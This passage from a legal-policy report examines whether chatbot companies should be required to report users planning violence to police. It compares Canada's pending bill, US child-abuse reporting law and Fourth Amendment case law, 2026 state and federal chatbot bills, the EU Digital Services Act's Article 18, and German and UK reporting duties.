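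If the bill passes, its chatbot rules will take time to develop. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that cabinet must first appoint the Commission's members and set up an office, and that the Commission must publish each proposed regulation for comment. Geist quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative member, telling the House that the government itself estimated 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill became law in the spring of 2027, the guidelines on calling the RCMP might not appear until the second half of 2028.

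Section 128 requires the minister to order a review of the Act within three years of the section taking effect, and to give Parliament a report within a year of the review's completion. The report must assess, after consultation with the RCMP, how well companies' voluntary measures work, and recommend whether to make reporting compulsory. If the section took effect at the start of 2028, the recommendation might not reach Parliament until 2032.

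## Reporting duties in United States and European law

American law allows online companies to report a planned attack, but *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) found no requirement to do so. The European Union has required such reports since 2024, but only from "hosting services", and lawyers disagree about whether chatbots qualify.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

The usual model for a wider American reporting duty is 18 U.S.C. 2258A, which covers child sexual abuse material. The statute, *Reporting requirements of providers* (U.S. Code, 2022), requires a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation, runs the tipline and forwards the reports to police in the United States and abroad.

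A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for knowingly failing to report, and up to $1 million if it does so again. Smaller companies face somewhat lower fines, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. Companies must also preserve the reported material for a year. The statute leaves most of a report's contents to the company's discretion, although Van Dort writes that a report must include the complete communication. A law on violent threats that gave companies the same discretion would let them leave their chatbots' replies out of reports.

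The law does not require companies to search for the material. Many do so voluntarily and must then report what they find. The tipline received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that year that police were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports to prioritize.

The duty also covers only apparent offences involving such material. A company that learns one may be planned or imminent is allowed, but not required, to report it. A duty to report planned shootings would therefore go further than the law that reformers want to copy.

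### Defining a threat

Possessing an image of child sexual abuse is itself a crime, but someone planning violence may not have committed one yet. Violent messages are also harder to judge without context, although context occasionally matters for images too. In 2022 the New York Times described a father who had photographed his toddler for a doctor. Google reported him over the photographs, and the police cleared him.

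Threatening someone is a crime, but a message to a chatbot may not count as a threat. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a threat, prosecutors must show that the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would find the words threatening. A person typing to a chatbot may not expect anyone to read the message. A reporting duty limited to criminal threats could miss many dangerous users, so lawmakers would have to base the duty on the level of risk.

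A law could require a report only when a user states an intention to kill and names a person or place. That test is fairly easy to apply, and it would cover the Florida analyst who threatened his former girlfriend. It would probably miss the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages of June 2025. A broader test, such as Canada's proposed "reasonable grounds to suspect", would lead to reports on more people like her, but also on many more novelists and angry customers who pose no threat.

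Van Dort suggests a duty to report "credible threats of serious imminent harm" to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. She concedes that this duty might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge. The difficulty is again the word "imminent", which OpenAI's own rule also contained in 2025. She also wants companies to report what their algorithms flag. Unless company staff checked the flags first, the experts could receive a huge number of harmless conversations.

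Diab, who opposes a duty, accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting to the police and make it clearer who is accountable. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to pass on. But Diab objects that the experts would still work from fragments of text, supplied by companies that continuously scan private conversations.

If one company banned a user who then moved to a competitor's chatbot, a shared tipline could connect the two companies' reports, which neither company could do alone. Diab doesn't consider this advantage. However, the tipline would need to keep files on people who had committed no crime, many of them harmless.

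### American bills of 2026

Several bills before American legislatures in 2026 deal with chatbots and danger without directly requiring companies to call the police about a user.

California's Protective AI Use Safety and Escalation (PAUSE) Act comes close to a reporting duty. It would apply when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others, according to a California Assembly analysis. The chatbot would first display a warning. If the user escalated or made another such statement, it would stop responding for 20 minutes and show contact details for a crisis line, according to BillTrack50.

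The bill would also require companies that run companion chatbots to publish a policy for handling these statements, including "notifying appropriate contacts or authorities" (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). This seems to leave each company to decide when to notify anyone, and the board's summary includes no deadline for notification. From 2028 companies would report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which is an unusual office to receive information about planned murders. People injured by violations of California's existing law on companion chatbots can sue for damages.

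The Illinois Senate bill *SB3261* would have the attorney general set up a way for AI developers, large chatbot providers and the public to report "a safety incident" related to certain models or chatbots. That term seems to fit a malfunction better than a user who makes threats. The bill went to a panel on AI and social media on 18 February.

The Illinois and California bills were both public before 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so that decision cannot have prompted either bill. The California analysis refers instead to delusions, self-harm, suicide and harm to others, and to lawsuits by bereaved families.

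The federal bills have other purposes. One, from Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, deals with dangerous models rather than dangerous users. It would have leading AI developers tell the Commerce Department about security breaches, safety incidents and any dangerous abilities their models turn out to have, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

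The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), published by Senator John Curtis of Utah, covers harms including physical harm and threats of violence. But it concerns risks to children that arise from their own or other people's use of chatbots, and the chatbot must have been a proximate cause of the harm. That definition would be hard to apply to a teenager who only confided a plan to a chatbot.

S. 3062, Senator Josh Hawley's bill, has advanced further. The Judiciary Committee's chairman reported an amended version on 11 May, according to the U.S. Senate (2026). It would require chatbots to check users' ages. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also have fined companies up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or imminent violence, a rule they could follow without contacting the police.

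The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the bills advancing through state legislatures and Congress under six main headings, including age verification, content safety and harm prevention. None is devoted to reports to the police, although a reporting provision could fit under harm prevention. American legislators seem to have concentrated on how chatbots affect users, especially young ones.

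### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative, so OpenAI can scan chats and give the police what it finds. A law that compelled the scanning could change this in four steps:

1. Courts can treat a private company as an agent of the state if the government required or strongly encouraged its search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.
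2. A law ordering AI companies to scan every chat for planned violence would put them in a similar position.
3. The companies would have no warrant and no reason to suspect most of the people they searched, so a court could find the searches unreasonable.
4. A judge could then exclude the chats from a trial, together with other evidence that the police found because of them.

Some compelled searches are constitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because they served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), however, it rejected a hospital's programme of testing pregnant women for cocaine and giving the results to the police. Scanning chats to prevent shootings also has a safety purpose, but if it leads directly to a police report, it looks more like the hospital programme.

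*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how the problem can arise even when a company searches voluntarily. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known child sexual abuse material, and AOL forwarded the email to the national centre. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that the centre was a government body, or at least an agent of the government, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. The courts later admitted the evidence anyway, finding that the investigators had acted in good faith.

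Other courts have confirmed that companies can scan voluntarily and then obey a duty to report. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that Yahoo and Facebook did not become government agents by investigating a user, even though the law required them to report what they found. A duty to report known threats would probably be upheld for the same reason.

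Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that nobody at the company has viewed. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the appeals court in Cincinnati allowed a detective to open, without a warrant, files that Google's software had matched to known images. A year later, in *United States v. Wilson*, the appeals court for the western states held that an officer needed a warrant to view such files because no Google employee had opened them. The appeals court in New York took a similar view in 2024 but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

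These rulings make human review more important for chatbots. The police can generally read messages without a warrant if an employee has already read them, but may need one if only software has flagged them. Even the reasoning in *Miller* would be hard to extend to chats, because a matched image is a copy of one that somebody has already seen, and a new message is not. Van Dort's tipline could also face this warrant problem if companies sent it flagged messages that nobody had read and a court treated it as a government body.

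All of this assumes that courts will protect chats as they protect email, and it matters less in an emergency, when the police can often search without a warrant to save a life. Excluding evidence affects the trial rather than the police response, so a badly designed law might help the police prevent a shooting but leave prosecutors unable to convict the person who planned it.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the constitutional risk by requiring reports but not searches, as section 2258A does. However, a company can then avoid the duty to report by not looking. A law that punished companies for missing threats they should have found would prevent this, but it would raise the constitutional problem again because companies could comply only by searching.

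### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, from internet providers to social networks. Article 18 imposes a reporting duty on hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms.

*Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from Germany's federal criminal police (Bundeskriminalamt), reproduces the article's wording. A company that becomes aware of information creating a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them "all relevant information available". This applies whether the crime has already happened, is under way or is "likely to take place".

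If the company cannot tell which country is involved, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. National law sets the penalties, which can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Article 18 is broader than OpenAI's 2025 threshold, because it covers attacks that are likely but not imminent. The duty applies only if the company suspects a crime, so a disturbing fantasy might not qualify. The company must then provide all relevant information, which should include the chatbot's replies when they help explain the user's messages. If Article 18 applied, Anthropic could hardly send only a summary, as it did in San Francisco.

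The DSA forbids EU countries from imposing a general obligation on companies to monitor what they store. Its duty to report, like the one in the American law on child sexual abuse material, depends on what a company already knows. It is unclear whether a flag that no employee has read makes a company "aware". If it does, the company would have to send the police some cases that no employee had assessed.

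The European Commission consulted companies, police and others about these difficulties between 18 November 2025 and 9 January 2026. It asked which parts of the process needed clarifying and which crimes each country's law includes, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026). The software trade association BSA (2026) replied that the offences, the concepts that trigger the duty and the competent authorities all needed clearer definitions. It also complained that companies have limited context and face differing national laws.

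The companies' complaint is reasonable, even though they have an interest in a narrow reporting duty. A firm that serves the whole EU may have to guess which country's law applies and then judge, from a few messages, whether something is a crime there.

### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT meets this definition. Users type the prompts, and they implicitly ask for storage because they expect to reopen and continue old conversations. Paying users can also build custom versions of ChatGPT, upload instructions and files to them, and share them with others.

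Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued the opposite in 2023, because the model produces a chatbot's text, whereas users write the posts on social media. In a 2011 ruling about eBay, the EU's highest court said that a service can lose the legal protection for hosts if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting sellers' offers. Hacker and colleagues reasoned that a service that writes the content itself is even less neutral.

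Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's output is not hosted content. For Article 18, the user's messages matter more, because they are where someone would reveal a plan. OpenAI stores those messages whatever its model writes in reply. It is harder to say whether users "request" this storage or whether it is just a by-product of getting an answer. Someone who turns on a temporary chat has arguably asked OpenAI not to store their messages.

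OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the company's critics some support on this point. It offers users a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16", another duty that applies to hosting services, but does not mention Article 18. OpenAI may offer the form because it accepts that it hosts some things, such as custom versions of ChatGPT, or it may just be cautious.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts and search the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks", undergo yearly independent audits and give regulators data on request. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in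 the EU in the six months to September, far above the 45 million at which these rules can apply.

The designation does not settle whether OpenAI must report dangerous users. Article 18 applies to hosting services, and the DSA never states whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is but acknowledge that scholars have not agreed. The designation also may not cover ordinary conversations. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) describes a user who asks for the names of election candidates, which the rules should cover, and then discusses whom to vote for, which they may not. By the same logic, the rules might cover a search for a school's opening hours but not a conversation about attacking the school.

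OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as one. The assessment must cover risks to public security and the protection of minors, among others. If the chat function does count, the Commission could ask how OpenAI deals with users who plan violence, and could criticise a weak process, but it could not use those rules to demand a report about a particular user. Tobias Mast, a German legal scholar, considers the designation defensible and expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it (2026, *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*).

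Stan also warns that if chatbots are treated like social networks, OpenAI might claim the protection that platforms have from liability for material users upload, and apply it to text that its own model wrote. Regulators could avoid this by treating the user's messages as hosted content and the chatbot's answers as OpenAI's own. OpenAI would then have to report threats but would not gain a defence for what ChatGPT said.

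In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, Kaun (2026) thinks chatbots "neatly fit" the definition of hosting and wants the EU to enforce the hosting rules now. Kaun, who works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cites the stabbing in Pirkkala. In the longer term, she wants a separate legal category for chatbots, with rules against manipulative design and stronger protection for minors. Most of these proposals concern how a chatbot treats its user. She does not discuss Article 18, the part of hosting law that could have required OpenAI to alert the Finnish police if it had noticed the boy.

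If Kaun is right, the duty has applied to ChatGPT since February 2024, when the Digital Services Act took full effect. No court is known to have ruled on this.

### National laws in Germany and the United Kingdom

Some European countries have older laws that punish people for not reporting a planned crime. Section 138 of the German Criminal Code applies to anyone who learns from a credible source of a planned murder, or certain other serious crimes, while there is still time to prevent it. The duty falls on individuals, so it could in principle apply to an employee who read a convincing plan, but not to one who read a violent story with no sign of a real plan. It would be harder to enforce against reviewers in California.

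British law has a narrower rule, which covers only violence meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence for failing to do so is ten years.

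The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 provides for companies to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but it contains no matching duty for planned violence. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act covered a chatbot if users could share its output with each other through the service, or if it searched several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot that offered neither feature could fall outside the Act. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, described standalone chatbots as in a "regulatory grey zone" under both British and EU law.

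### Arguments over a reporting duty

In an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, said that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far". She considered the question especially difficult for companies that do not already screen chats. But she found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people new kinds of information that could help them carry out mass killings.

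Supporters of a reporting duty can answer that a law like section 2258A or Article 18 does not require anyone to search. This is a good reply to the legal objection, but politicians would be tempted to require scanning as well after the next missed attack.

Privacy advocates warned Canadian ministers in March that regulation could expose people's intimate exchanges with chatbots, according to The Logic (2026). But companies already scan chats without such a law. A statute could improve privacy if it limited what companies may send, how long the police may keep it and what else they may use it for. Article 18 does little of this, since it requires companies to provide all relevant information.

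On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors made the opposite complaint in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. Writing on behalf of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group that includes all five New York City district attorneys, they said many AI platforms "continually neglect" to flag or end dangerous conversations or to alert the police, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They cited the Tumbler Ridge shooting and suicides in Florida and Texas.

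The prosecutors want human reviewers to check high-risk conversations about firearms, and they want companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI has said since April that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, so the complaint is strongest for plans that fall below that threshold.

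The letters asked companies to change their own rules, and requested meetings rather than a new law. A bad law would also create problems for prosecutors, who would have to argue in court that a search it compelled was lawful.

Diab mainly objects that fear of penalties would produce too many reports. The experience of banks supports him. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and critics have long complained that the institutions file defensively, because a missed report can cost them far more than an unnecessary one. Allowing companies to send doubtful cases to a crisis team, as the prosecutors suggest, would spare some users a police visit, but it would not reduce the number of cases someone has to assess.

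A law could reduce the incentive to over-report by penalising only companies that knowingly ignore a clear threat, and by protecting those that honestly misjudge one, whether they report a harmless user or fail to report a dangerous one. Section 2258A already punishes only knowing failures. With violent messages, though, a company could often say it had not thought the threat was real. OpenAI's managers could have said so about Tumbler Ridge, and a prosecutor would have needed their internal messages to prove otherwise.
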